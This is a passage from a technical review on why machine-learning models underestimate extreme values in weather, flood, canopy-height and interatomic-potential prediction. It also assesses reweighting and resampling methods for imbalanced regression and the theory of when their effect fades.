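They measured α in two heat waves and two cold outbreaks, at places where the temperature was at least two standard deviations from normal. That threshold is much less extreme than a record, so the measurements don't exactly match the formula's definition of δ. In five-day forecasts, the steepest slope for heat was Aurora's, at about 0.28, while the slopes for cold ranged from about 0.34 to 0.56. AIFS, ECMWF's network, had a slope of almost zero in the Pacific Northwest heat wave but about 0.44 in both cold outbreaks.

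Garg and colleagues suggest that AIFS's training removed the bias for heat but not for cold, perhaps because cold outbreaks involve different processes that the training data cover poorly. They also note that networks with similar architectures had very different slopes. For example, GraphCast and AIFS both pass information along a graph, but GraphCast's slope was higher in heat waves.

This is weak evidence that training matters more. Each event has only one start date, so a single lucky or unlucky forecast could change a model's slope. The ten models differ in architecture, loss and data all at once, so we can't attribute a difference between models to any one of these. A model with a slope near zero could also still have a constant error, such as forecasting 3 degrees too cool at every margin.

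The theory behind the formula does little to support it. Its proof is a sketch that approximates the network and the true relation by straight lines near the edge of the training data, then assumes that squared error makes the network's line less steep. Almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, so a roughly linear bias does not confirm that squared error is the cause. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the slopes vary more between models than the theory predicts. FourCastNet 3 had the steepest slope in the Texas freeze of February 2021, above 0.55, though it was not trained with squared error.

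Differences in predictability could produce similar slopes. In the Gaussian example, the slope is 1 − R², so an ideal forecast that explains 72 percent of the variance has a slope of 0.28, and one that explains 56 percent has a slope of 0.44. Cold outbreaks might have steeper slopes simply because they are harder to predict five days ahead. This explanation would also fit the finding that slopes generally increase with lead time. Comparing each slope with the share of variance the model explains would help separate the two causes.

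Garg and colleagues also argue that the ten models make largely the same errors. They averaged the models' errors at each place and calculated what share of the total squared error this average accounts for. For the height of a pressure level in the middle atmosphere, the share was about 0.50 after one day and 0.62 after eight. They take this to suggest that architecture is not the main limit.

But a perfectly calibrated ensemble would give a similar number. If the truth and ten forecasts were all random draws from the same distribution with variance 1, the squared error of the average forecast would be 1.1 and the variance among the forecasts 0.9. The share would then be 1.1/(1.1 + 0.9), or 0.55. The measured values therefore suggest that in ordinary weather the ten models' forecasts differ about as much as they should, but we can infer little from them about what causes the errors.

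The best evidence that training matters is an experiment cited by Garg and colleagues, in which other researchers changed only GraphCast's loss and kept the network and data the same. The finest detail that the forecasts represented well improved from about 1,250 kilometres to 160. The loss can therefore cause smoothing, but sharper forecasts may still get extremes wrong, as those from FGN and GenCast did with cyclone winds.

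## Records from floods, forests and atomic simulation

Like neural networks that forecast weather, those that predict river flow from weather, tree height from satellite images and energy from the positions of atoms tend to underestimate the highest values. Their inputs and architectures differ, which helps to narrow down the causes.

### Floods rarer than those in training

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, trained LSTMs on 498 US catchments. They first estimated the return period of each year's highest flow, meaning the average time between floods at least that large on the same river. They then trained the models only on years whose highest flow had a return period of five years or less, and tested them on years with rarer floods.

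They compared an ordinary LSTM with a version that has to conserve water, and with two conventional models. The Sacramento model tracks water through simplified soil stores, and the US National Water Model simulates physical processes. The efficiency score in the table is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one that always gives the average flow. The figures are medians across catchments:

| Model | Efficiency | Bias in the highest 2 percent of flows |
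|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% |
| Water-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.67 | −20% |

All four models underestimated high flows, but the ordinary LSTM had the smallest bias. For yearly peaks with return periods of 25 to 100 years, the National Water Model did slightly better, but it had the advantage of calibration data that did not exclude rare floods.

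Frame and colleagues conclude that extreme floods do not make data-driven models less reliable than conventional ones. But they calibrated the Sacramento model on each river separately and trained the LSTM on all 498 catchments together. A flow that is extreme for one river, relative to its catchment area, may be ordinary for another. The LSTM may therefore have learned from comparable floods elsewhere, as GraphCast probably did for Dubai's rainfall.

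The water-conserving LSTM's poorer result surprised the researchers. They had expected the constraint to help in unusually heavy rain, when an ordinary LSTM can fail to account for some of the water.

### The ceiling on an LSTM's output

An LSTM has a maximum output that no amount of rain can raise. Each day it updates a list of cell states c, which serve as its memory, and calculates a list of hidden values h from them:

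cₜ = f·cₜ₋₁ + i·g

hₜ = o·tanh(cₜ)

The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1. They control how much old memory the network keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it passes on. The new information g lies between −1 and 1 and depends on the day's weather and the previous hidden values. Since tanh also lies between −1 and 1, so does every hidden value. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the hidden values plus a bias, so

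ŷ = Σ wⱼhⱼ + b ≤ Σ |wⱼ| + b

If the absolute weights add up to 9 and the bias is 0.5, the prediction cannot exceed 9.5 standardised units. For training flows with an average of 3 mm a day and a standard deviation of 5 mm a day, this limit is 3 + 9.5 × 5 = 50.5 mm a day.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated this ceiling for five LSTMs trained on 196 Swiss catchments. It averaged 73 mm a day, but the training data contained 66 days with higher flows, up to 183 mm, so the networks could not reproduce the largest floods they were trained on.

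The researchers also tested the networks on storms beyond the record. On 201 wet days in 25 catchments, they replaced the actual rain with amounts that Swiss meteorologists expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest predicted flow was 60 mm, after 304 mm of rain in one day. Even 1,000 mm a day for several days did not produce a higher prediction.

For the event with the most runoff in each catchment, the 300-year storm had 43 percent more rain than the 50-year storm, but the LSTMs predicted only 25 percent more flow. A hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model, predicted 48 percent more flow. Hydrologists usually expect the share of rain that runs off to stay the same or rise in heavier storms, because saturated ground absorbs less water.

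The LSTMs' response therefore looks wrong, but there are no measured floods from these artificial storms to check it against. Baste and colleagues also changed only the rain, not the temperature or sunshine. With the actual rain on the same 201 days, the LSTMs were slightly more accurate than the hybrid model, with a typical error of 1.08 mm compared with 1.22 mm, so someone who tested only on recorded weather might have preferred them.

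*HydroTuring* (2026) reports a similar response in another network, a publicly released flood LSTM. Given storms up to ten times as large as the biggest in the test record, the LSTM predicted that only 35 of 526 mm of added rain would become runoff. But the test used an imaginary average catchment and derived some weather inputs from others, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of the full forecasting system.

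### Why predictions stop below the ceiling

The Swiss networks reached only 60 mm, although their average ceiling was 73 mm. The equation for the cell states partly explains this. Since i·g is below 1, one day's weather adds less than 1 to a cell state. Starting from zero, tanh(c) can rise to at most 0.76 in one day and 0.995 in three.

The experiments fit this calculation. In one catchment, a one-day storm brought at most 32 of the 64 hidden units close to their limits, while a three-day storm brought up to 52. Making a one-day storm heavier hardly changed that number. Baste and colleagues found that the gates often kept the extra rain from affecting the memory.

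Training can raise the ceiling by increasing the output weights, and larger networks and more varied data also raised it:

| Hidden units and training data | Highest flow in training (mm a day) | Ceiling | Highest prediction in storm tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256, Swiss | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64, Swiss and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256, Swiss and US | 299 | 193 | 110 |

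A higher ceiling did not always lead to much higher predictions. When the researchers added a penalty for the largest squared error, the ceiling rose above 100 mm, but the highest prediction they compared rose only from 60 to 63 mm. Median efficiency on ordinary test data fell from 0.84 to 0.75.

Baste and colleagues could not determine why training left the predictions so low. The possible causes they suggest include the rarity of large floods, noisy data and the use of squared error. Squared error alone is not a convincing explanation, because it penalises large errors heavily. The predictions cannot exceed 73 mm, so the error on the 183 mm flood is at least 110 mm. That adds as much squared error as 12,100 errors of 1 mm on the same river. But if similar weather usually produces smaller floods, squared error favours a prediction near the average of those floods.

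Dropout may also have lowered the ceiling. During training, the researchers randomly switched off 40 percent of the hidden values before the output layer, which discourages large output weights. They did not test whether this affected the ceiling.

The two main flood studies are compatible, because an LSTM can underestimate large floods and still do better than a conventional model. About 78 percent of the test years used by Frame and colleagues had return periods of only 5 to 25 years, while the Swiss tests used storms with return periods of 50 to 300 years. The US network also had 128 hidden units and more varied training data, so the maximum flow it could predict was probably higher.

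A ceiling can also make an ensemble overconfident. If all its members have similar ceilings, their predictions for an extreme flood will be close together but far too low.

### Mapping the height of tall trees

In *A high-resolution canopy height model of the Earth*, Lang, Jetz and colleagues (2023) mapped vegetation height from visible and infrared Sentinel-2 satellite images. The reference heights came from GEDI, a laser instrument on the International Space Station that measures the canopy within circles about 25 metres wide. The dataset had 600 million examples, and they held out a fifth of the regions for testing. They trained five convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in images.

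The typical error was 6.0 metres, and on average the map was 1.3 metres too high. It was about 2 metres too high for vegetation with a measured height between 5 and 20 metres, while the bias between 20 and 35 metres was below 1 metre. Above 35 metres, the map was too low, and the bias grew with height.

As with the record river days, grouping cases by the measured value makes even an ideal model look biased. If a 35-metre forest and a 45-metre one look the same in images, the best prediction for both is a height in between. The pattern therefore does not show that tall trees were too rare in training.

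Lang and colleagues nevertheless attributed part of the bias to rarity and adjusted for it. They sorted the training heights into 1-metre bins and retrained the networks' final layer for the mean height, giving each example in bin k a weight proportional to

1/√Nₖ

where Nₖ is the number of examples in the bin. An example from a bin with a hundredth as many examples gets ten times the weight. The whole bin then has a tenth of the common bin's total weight, instead of a hundredth. Weighting by 1/Nₖ would make the totals equal, but the milder correction worked better. The researchers left the variance output unchanged, because retraining it as well made the reported uncertainty less accurate.

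They also gave the networks geographical coordinates and combined predictions from several images of each place. Their map's average bias across height bands was −1.7 metres, compared with −7.1 metres for an earlier global map by Potapov and colleagues. That map used different satellite images and a different method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. Lang and colleagues describe the overestimates for low vegetation as a trade-off for better results on tall trees. Some of the improvement may be like that of the stretched weather forecast, which did better on extremes without containing more information.

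The reported uncertainty combined the variance each network predicted with the differences between predictions for the same place. It helped find errors, as removing the most uncertain 20 percent of predictions reduced the typical error from 6.0 to 5.2 metres. Uncertainty was also high in Alaska and the Yukon, which lie north of GEDI's coverage, though clouds and snow may have contributed. The calibration tests grouped predictions by their reported uncertainty, so they do not show whether that uncertainty was large enough for the tallest trees.

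### A later map with more detailed images

In *CHMv2*, Brandt, Yi and colleagues (2026) mapped heights using satellite images with details smaller than a metre and reference heights from laser scanners on aircraft. On their airborne test data, their map's average absolute error was 3.0 metres, compared with 8.4 metres for Lang and colleagues' map and 4.9 metres for Potapov and colleagues' map.

This comparison is unfair to the map by Lang and colleagues, which gives the canopy-top height within a 25-metre circle. The airborne data give heights metre by metre, so even a correct value on that map will often be higher than the reference. In an earlier test, Lang and colleagues converted airborne measurements to their map's definition of height. Their map had a typical error of 7.9 metres, compared with 9.1 metres for the map by Potapov and colleagues.

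Brandt and colleagues also tried showing a network tall trees more often during training. This reduced the average error for trees above 35 metres by at least 2 metres, while the average error over all heights stayed at 3.07 metres on the satellite test set. The result does not show whether the network distinguished tall trees better or simply predicted greater heights.

The network still underestimated the tallest canopies. It could predict heights of up to 96 metres but rarely predicted more than 74 metres, which the researchers attribute to the scarcity of taller examples. The underestimates were worst in images taken when trees had no leaves or the sun was low, so poor images probably contributed too.

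### Atomic forces that are too weak

Interatomic potentials are a cleaner test because their inputs contain almost everything needed to calculate the target. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, three graph networks meant to work for most chemical elements. The networks were trained mainly on DFT calculations that move atoms step by step into a stable arrangement, so most examples were already close to stable, with low energies and weak forces.

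Deng and colleagues simulated 1,000 compounds absent from the training data at 1,000 kelvin and took ten high-energy arrangements of each. For each compound, they plotted the predicted forces against the DFT forces and fitted a straight line. A slope of 0.8 means the predicted forces were typically 80 percent of the DFT values. For each of the three potentials, the slope was below 1 in more than 90 percent of compounds, an effect they call softening.

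The potentials also underestimated most of the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through a crystal. The average absolute error ranged from 0.30 electronvolts for MACE-MP-0 to 0.49 for M3GNet. Under the standard rate formula, a barrier that is 0.30 electronvolts too low makes the predicted jump rate at room temperature about 100,000 times too high.

An ideal potential would have a slope of 1. Deng and colleagues attribute the softening to the shortage of high-energy examples. Random variation in the outcome cannot explain it, because DFT gives essentially the same energy each time for the same arrangement of atoms. Since all three potentials share the bias, agreement between them would not reveal it.

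### How many added examples are enough?

If every predicted force were 80 percent of the true value, one DFT calculation would be enough to find the ratio, and dividing by 0.8 would correct every prediction. Deng and colleagues report that a linear correction based on a single added example removed much of the softening. One example provides many values to fit because it includes three force components for every atom. The correction cannot remove errors that differ from one arrangement of atoms to another.

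In *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, Wong and Yang (2026) tested a harder case by adapting a version of MACE trained on solid crystals to a liquid containing choline chloride, citric acid and dissolved metal ions. In one method, they ran five separate simulations with the original potential, then trained it once on up to 50 snapshots for which they had done DFT calculations. In the other, they retrained the potential after each stage of one continuous simulation and used each improved version to generate the next examples.

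| Examples added | Energy error, single round | Energy error, repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| 21 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 5.8 |

The errors were measured on 22 separate test structures and are given in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Ten examples halved the error with either method, but further examples from the original potential did not help. Wong and Yang explain that the original potential's bias kept the simulations away from some of the arrangements the new potential needed to learn. Potentials trained in a single round also produced chemical reactions that should not occur. The repeated method used one longer simulation instead of five short ones, which may account for some of its advantage. Force errors were similar for both methods and depended mainly on the number of examples.

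### Separating the causes

| Possible cause | Floods | Forests | Atomic simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce examples | Plausible | Supported by the sampling test | Best supported |
| Bounded output | Certain for flows above the ceiling | Unlikely in the later map | No similar limit known |
| Errors in the measured target | Likely at high flows | Likely, from GEDI position errors and steep slopes | None from sensors, since DFT supplies the target |
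| Uninformative input | Plausible without soil moisture | Likely in dense forest or poor images | Unlikely |

For floods, the first two causes are hard to separate. The ceiling depends on the network's learned weights, and a shortage of large floods may have kept those weights small. Below the ceiling, missing information about soil moisture could produce the same underestimates as a shortage of examples. Errors in the river gauges could hide the true size of either effect.

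Grouping forest sites by predicted instead of measured height would help explain why the network underestimates tall trees. If the underestimation then disappeared, it would be due to height differences that the network could not distinguish in the images, and reweighting the same images would not supply the missing information.

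## Trials of reweighting and resampling

Reweighting multiplies the training loss of rare examples so that they count for more. Resampling changes how often training uses each example. Both are easy to apply because they need no new data. Whether they help depends on why a model predicts rare examples badly, how long it trains and how its users score it.

### What a weight does and what it costs

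When training examples have density p but the model should do well on a target population with density q, importance weighting usually gives each example the weight q/p. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, explain that the weighted average of any quantity over the training data then equals, in expectation, its plain average over the target population. A uniform q gives inverse-density weights, which are proportional to 1/p. The method cannot help beyond the training range, where p is zero and there are no examples to weight.

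The cost is extra noise. If each recorded value has noise of variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ²·Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An unweighted average of n values has variance σ²/n, so the weighted average is as precise as an unweighted one with

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

values, which is the effective sample size. Take 990 ordinary examples with a weight of 1 and 10 extremes with a weight of 99, so that the two groups count equally. The weights add up to 1,980 and their squares to 99,000, so n_eff is 1,980²/99,000, or about 40. Smaller weights cost much less:

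| Weight on each of the 10 extremes | Their share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3% | 963 |
| 10 | 9% | 597 |
| 99 | 50% | 40 |

This formula describes the estimate of a single average. A network estimates many values at once, and the weights matter only where it has to compromise between examples. Suppose the flow is 0 on the 990 ordinary days and 10 on the 10 extreme ones. If the inputs look the same on all these days, the model must predict a single number, which is 0.1 without weights and 5 if each extreme day has a weight of 99. If the inputs distinguish the extreme days and the model is flexible enough, it predicts 0 and 10 with or without the weights.

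Resampling can replace weights. Showing the network each extreme example 99 times as often has the same average effect as giving it a weight of 99. Discarding ordinary examples until only 10 remain, as many as there are extremes, also balances the groups, but the effective sample size falls to 20.

Neural networks are usually trained on small random batches of data, many of which may contain no rare examples. If 1 percent of examples are rare and each batch holds 64, about 53 percent of batches have none. Moukpe, Chan and Zhang (2025), in *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications*, avoid this by sorting the examples by target value, dividing the sorted list into as many groups as there are examples in a batch, and drawing one example from each group.

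### Weighting by target or by input

Engineers can calculate the density from the inputs or from the targets, and the two choices have different effects. For a given input x, the prediction that minimises the weighted squared error is

E[w·y | x] / E[w | x]

If the weight depends only on the input, the best prediction is the conditional mean, because all outcomes for a given input get the same weight and it cancels. Such weights only change where a limited model is most accurate. If the weight depends on the target, the best prediction moves towards the rarer outcomes, because they get more weight than other outcomes for the same input.

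The earlier Gaussian example, with an ideal forecast m and an R² of 0.64, shows how far it moves. Inverse-density weights on the target are proportional to exp(y²/2). Multiplying the distribution of outcomes around m by these weights gives another Gaussian, with mean m/R² and variance (1 − R²)/R². A forecast of 2.56 therefore becomes 4:

| Forecast | Typical error over all cases | Typical error when the outcome is 4 | How often the forecast reaches 4 |
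|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal average | 0.60 | 1.52 | Once in 3.5 million cases |
| With inverse-density weights on the target | 0.75 | 0.75 | Once in 1,500 cases |

The weighted forecast is again a multiple of the ideal one, this time by a factor of 1.56. Outcomes of 4 or more occur only once in 32,000 cases, so about 97 percent of the weighted model's forecasts of 4 or more would be false alarms. The weighted forecast would still rank first in a test that gives every target value equal importance.

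Weighting examples by their target values also distorts the predicted uncertainty. If the network learns a mean and a variance with the same weights, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.75 around its forecast of 4, so its 95 percent interval runs from 2.53 to 5.47. The outcomes for those inputs average 2.56, and only about 52 percent of them fall inside the interval. This may be why Lang and colleagues got less accurate uncertainty estimates for canopy heights when they retrained the variance output with weights.

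Most methods for imbalanced regression weight each example by how rare its target value is, so a day with an unusual combination of rain, snow and warmth gets no extra weight if the river's flow was ordinary. A flood that followed unremarkable weather gets a large weight, which raises the forecasts for all similar days. Weighting by how rare the inputs are avoids both problems, but estimating a density is much harder for the river network's 1,100 inputs than for one target.

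### Methods designed for regression

Inverse-density weights need an estimate of how common each target is. The simplest method is to sort the targets into bins and count them, but each count ignores the neighbouring bins. *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2021) compared two photograph datasets cut down to identical label counts, one with 100 classes and the other with faces aged 0 to 99. The correlation between a label's count and its test error was −0.76 for the classes but only −0.47 for the ages, because a network can learn about 41-year-olds from people aged 40 and 42.

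Label distribution smoothing takes those neighbours into account by replacing the density p with

p̃(y′) = ∫ k(y, y′) p(y) dy

where the kernel k is large when the targets y and y′ are close. Each example's weight is then 1/p̃. Suppose the kernel gives a bin half the influence and each adjacent bin a quarter. A bin with 2 examples between two bins of 40 has a smoothed count of 21, while one with 2 examples between two empty bins has a smoothed count of 1. Ordinary counts would give both bins the same weight, but smoothing gives the isolated one 21 times as much. In the age data, the correlation between the smoothed density and the error was −0.83.

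Feature distribution smoothing applies the same idea to the network's last internal representation. Yang and colleagues found that the average features for age 30 resembled those for age 1 more than those for age 17, apparently because the network had too few pictures of small children to learn distinct features for them. The method has four steps:

1. For each target bin b, calculate the mean μ_b and covariance Σ_b of the features.
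2. Average these statistics with those of nearby bins, using a kernel, to get μ̃_b and Σ̃_b.
3. Adjust each example's features z to match the smoothed statistics: z̃ = Σ̃_b^(1/2) Σ_b^(−1/2) (z − μ_b) + μ̃_b.
4. Predict the target from z̃, calculate the loss and update the network. Update the statistics after each pass through the data.

With a single feature, step 3 measures how many standard deviations an example lies from its bin's mean, then places it the same number of smoothed standard deviations from the smoothed mean. The step requires the example's true target, so the method is used only in training.

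DenseLoss, which Michael Steininger and colleagues proposed in 2021, also smooths the target density, but its weights fall linearly as density rises. The weight is proportional to 1 − αd, where d is the density divided by its highest value and α sets the strength of the weighting. With α = 0.9, the most common targets get a relative weight of 0.1, targets a hundredth as common get 0.991, and targets a thousandth as common get 0.999. DenseLoss therefore avoids extreme weights on the rarest examples, whereas inverse-density weights would differ tenfold between the last two groups.

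Balanced MSE, from 2022, changes the loss instead of weighting examples. It treats the network's output ŷ as the centre of a Gaussian distribution of outcomes in an imaginary population where all targets are equally common. Multiplying that distribution by the training density p(y), and rescaling it to add up to 1, gives the distribution that the training data should show. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability this assigns to the recorded target:

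L = −log [ N(y; ŷ, s²)·p(y) / ∫ N(y′; ŷ, s²)·p(y′) dy′ ]

N is the Gaussian density and s is its standard deviation. In the Gaussian example, with a suitable s, the best output is again m/R², so Balanced MSE and inverse-density weights on the target have the same optimal forecast and produce the same false alarms.

Synthetic oversampling creates new rare examples. SMOTER, a method from 2013, places a new example on the line between two rare ones, interpolating both inputs and target. SMOGN also uses random noise. Interpolation works if the true function is nearly straight between the two examples. For x², the point halfway between x = 4 and x = 6 would get a target of 26 instead of 25, a small error. But the average of two photographs of faces is not a realistic photograph of someone of intermediate age. Interpolation also cannot produce an example more extreme than the pair it starts from.

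### The 2021 benchmark

Yang and colleagues tested these ideas on five tasks, including estimating age from photographs, distance from images of rooms, and the similarity of two sentences. They trained on imbalanced data but tested on roughly equal numbers of examples across the range of targets. They grouped the target bins by whether each had many training examples (over 100), a medium number (20 to 100) or few (under 20).

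The table shows average absolute errors in years on two age datasets. IMDB-WIKI had 191,500 training photographs and AgeDB had 12,200.

| Method | IMDB-WIKI: many | Medium | Few | AgeDB: many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 7.23 | 15.12 | 26.33 | 6.62 | 9.55 | 13.67 |
| SMOTER | 7.42 | 14.15 | 25.28 | 7.39 | 8.65 | 12.28 |
| Square-root inverse weights | 7.24 | 12.44 | 22.76 | 7.16 | 8.80 | 11.20 |
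| The same, with label and feature smoothing | 7.20 | 12.61 | 22.19 | 7.01 | 8.24 | 10.79 |

Most of the improvement on rare ages came from the plain square-root weights. The two kinds of smoothing reduced those errors by only about another half a year. On AgeDB, every remedy in the table made predictions for common ages worse. Even with the best remedy, the average error for rare ages on IMDB-WIKI was still 22 years.

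The trade-off was clearer in distance estimation. With both kinds of smoothing, the typical error fell by 11 percent for distances with few examples and rose by 13 percent for those with many. But rarer values were not always harder to predict. On sentence similarity, plain training did worst on scores with a moderate number of examples, where its squared error was 1.52, compared with 0.98 for scores with few examples.

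In another test, Yang and colleagues removed some ages from the training data. Smoothing reduced the error by 15 percent for missing ages within the range of the remaining data, but by only 6 percent for ages outside that range. These tests withheld data by target value, so the photographs themselves may not have been unusual.

The balanced test sets favour weights on the target, because forecasts that treat all ages as equally likely score better on such sets. On IMDB-WIKI the weights hardly changed the error for common ages, so they seem to have done little harm there. A test with natural frequencies would give common ages more influence and could show more harm.

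Later methods improved these scores, though not consistently. *RankSim* (Gong, Mori and Tung, 2022) added a penalty that encourages examples to have the same order of similarity in their internal features as in their targets. For example, the features of a 21-year-old should be closest to those of a 25-year-old, then a one-year-old, then a 70-year-old. With square-root weights, this reduced the AgeDB error to 9.89 years for rare ages and 6.34 for common ones, whereas the methods in the table did not improve both.

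*Uncertainty Voting Ensemble for Imbalanced Deep Regression* (Jiang, Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues, 2023) compared more of the methods on the same data. Balanced MSE did worse than plain training on AgeDB in all three ranges, with an error of 14.30 years for rare ages. On IMDB-WIKI it reduced the error for rare ages to 23.29 years but slightly increased it for common ones. DenseLoss gave an error of 13.07 years for rare ages on AgeDB but raised the error for common ages from 6.62 to 8.36 years.

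Their own method trains several output layers on one shared network. Each layer weights training examples by 1/f^p, where f is the bin's count and p ranges across the layers from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full inverse weighting). Every layer also predicts its own uncertainty, and the method uses the prediction with the lowest uncertainty. On AgeDB, the error for rare ages fell to 7.80 years, 43 percent below plain training, and the error for common ages was 6.55 years. This suggests that a network can learn when to use a heavily weighted prediction instead of applying the same compromise everywhere. But some of the competing figures came from earlier papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gap between methods.

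### Forecasting solar particles

Moukpe and colleagues tested several of these methods on more severe imbalance, where the most common target bin has over 1,000 times as many examples as the rarest. Two of their five tasks concern solar energetic particles, bursts of fast protons that can endanger astronauts and damage equipment. The first is to predict the change in proton intensity from measurements of electrons and of coronal mass ejections, which are eruptions of plasma from the Sun. The second is to predict the peak proton intensity from the ejections alone. The important rare cases make up about 1 percent of the data in the first task and about 2 percent in the second.

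Their method, CISIR, combines flexible weights, the sorted batches described earlier and an added penalty for low correlation between predictions and targets. The table gives average absolute errors:

| Method | Change in intensity: all cases | Rare cases | Peak intensity: all cases | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root weights with both kinds of smoothing | 0.177 | 0.566 | 1.681 | 4.314 |
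| Balanced MSE | 0.161 | 0.659 | 1.683 | 3.614 |
| DenseLoss | 0.071 | 0.626 | 0.237 | 2.245 |
| CISIR with weights of 1/d^α | 0.089 | 0.606 | 1.173 | 1.376 |
| CISIR | 0.184 | 0.441 | 0.335 | 1.875 |

For changes in intensity, CISIR's error on rare cases was 30 percent lower than DenseLoss's, but its error over all cases was 2.6 times as high. Moukpe and colleagues rank the methods by the average of these two errors, and CISIR ranks first on both tasks. This average gives half its weight to the rare cases, which are about 1 percent of the data. An operator who cared equally about every forecast would choose DenseLoss.

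If the peak intensities are natural logarithms, as the threshold of ln(10) for a rare event suggests, an error of 1.875 means the prediction is off by a factor of about 6.5. The variant with weights of 1/d^α reduced this factor to about 4, but its error over all cases was five times that of DenseLoss.

The main comparison includes no unweighted network, so it doesn't show how much any of the weights helped. It also used settings for Balanced MSE and the smoothing methods that their designers published for other data, which may have put these methods at a disadvantage.

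CISIR calculates its weights as (1 − d^α)^(1/α), where d is again the relative density. The best α for changes in intensity was 0.01. At that value, the rarest examples get about 1,700 times the weight of examples only twice as common, so the squared error depends almost entirely on a few cases. Ordinary examples then influence training mainly through the correlation penalty, which weights all cases equally on this task. That would explain why removing the penalty raised the combined error from 0.313 to 1.160, while switching to ordinary inverse weights raised it only to 0.362.

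Across the five tasks, the best strength of weighting was not clearly related to how imbalanced the data were. With weights of 1/d^α, the best α was 0.7 for both the least and the most imbalanced datasets. Engineers therefore have to choose the strength by testing, which is difficult when the held-out data contain few rare cases.

### Why the effect can fade with training

Byrd and Lipton trained a network to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share was no longer clearly related to the weights.

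The networks had also learned similar functions. On average, 82 percent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78 percent of networks with the same weighting but different random starts. The comparison is rough because each differently weighted model was a majority vote of nine networks, which tends to increase agreement.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a similar result for regression. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) The argument is simplest for a linear model with more adjustable coefficients than training examples:

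1. The model predicts θ·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by the coefficients θ. A step of gradient descent changes θ by −η·Σ qᵢ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, where η is the step size and qᵢ is the weight of example i.
2. This change is always a combination of the training inputs xᵢ. The weights alter how much of each input the step adds, but they introduce no new directions.
3. The total change after any number of steps is therefore also a combination of the n training inputs, with n unknown amounts.
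4. Fitting all n examples exactly gives n equations for these amounts. If no training input is a combination of the others, there is only one solution.

For example, let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 1 and 5, and start with all coefficients at zero. The final coefficients must be a·(1, 0, 1) + b·(0, 1, 1), and an exact fit requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 5. The only solution is a = −1 and b = 3, which gives coefficients of (−1, 3, 2). The prediction for a new input of (0, 0, 1) is then 2, whether the second example had a weight of 1 or 1,000.

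A very wide network behaves almost like a linear model whose inputs are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight, as in the neural tangent kernel. Zhai and colleagues proved that, after long enough training, the difference between the predictions of networks trained with and without reweighting shrinks to zero as width grows. This holds for every test input within a fixed distance of the origin, including inputs in sparse regions.

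The proof requires:

- gradient descent with a small step size, continued until the network fits every example;
- example weights that settle at positive values;
- a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU;
- training examples that the network can tell apart, in the sense of step 4.

The last condition fails if two days have identical inputs but different flows. No function can fit both days exactly, so the weights still affect the compromise between the two flows.

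A penalty on large changes to the network's weights can preserve some of the effect of reweighting, but only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues showed that if the average training loss falls below ε, predictions with and without reweighting differ by at most an amount proportional to √ε. They illustrated this with a linear model trained on six images of digits, five zeros and a one. Training with and without reweighting produced the same coefficients under a weak penalty. When the penalty was 100 times as strong, the coefficients differed and the model no longer fitted all six images.

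Byrd and Lipton had found something similar for classification. Batch normalisation and a penalty on large weights each preserved part of the effect of reweighting, but dropout did not. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect even when reweighting did not, probably because it changes which points the network has to fit.

The theorem therefore does not cover many of the models in earlier sections. The Swiss river networks could not reproduce the largest floods in their training data, so fitting some examples better still meant fitting others worse. In the solar study, training stopped early, and the networks used batch normalisation and a penalty on large weights. In such cases reweighting can change the final model but may not improve it.

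### What early stopping preserves

Reweighting can also help by changing the order in which a network learns. In the earlier example, where the sparse region has a quarter of the dense region's density, a weight of 4 on the sparse region would cut its remaining error after 300 steps from 47 percent to 5 percent, the same as in the dense region. After 2,000 steps, less than 1 percent would remain even without the weight, so reweighting would make almost no difference.

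Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, observed this pattern in classification. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With plain training, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it learned the distinctions more evenly and had learned them all by about step 70. These step counts describe performance on the training data.

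Their explanation uses a simplified model in which each training example has its own adjustable features, so the images play no role. The table of correct labels breaks down into separate patterns, such as the difference between the two common classes. Each pattern has a singular value σ that measures its size in the table, and the network learns it in time proportional to 1/σ. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the singular value for the difference between the common classes is √R times the value for the difference between the rare classes. With R = 10, the network learns to tell the common classes apart about 3.2 times as fast as it learns to tell the rare ones apart.

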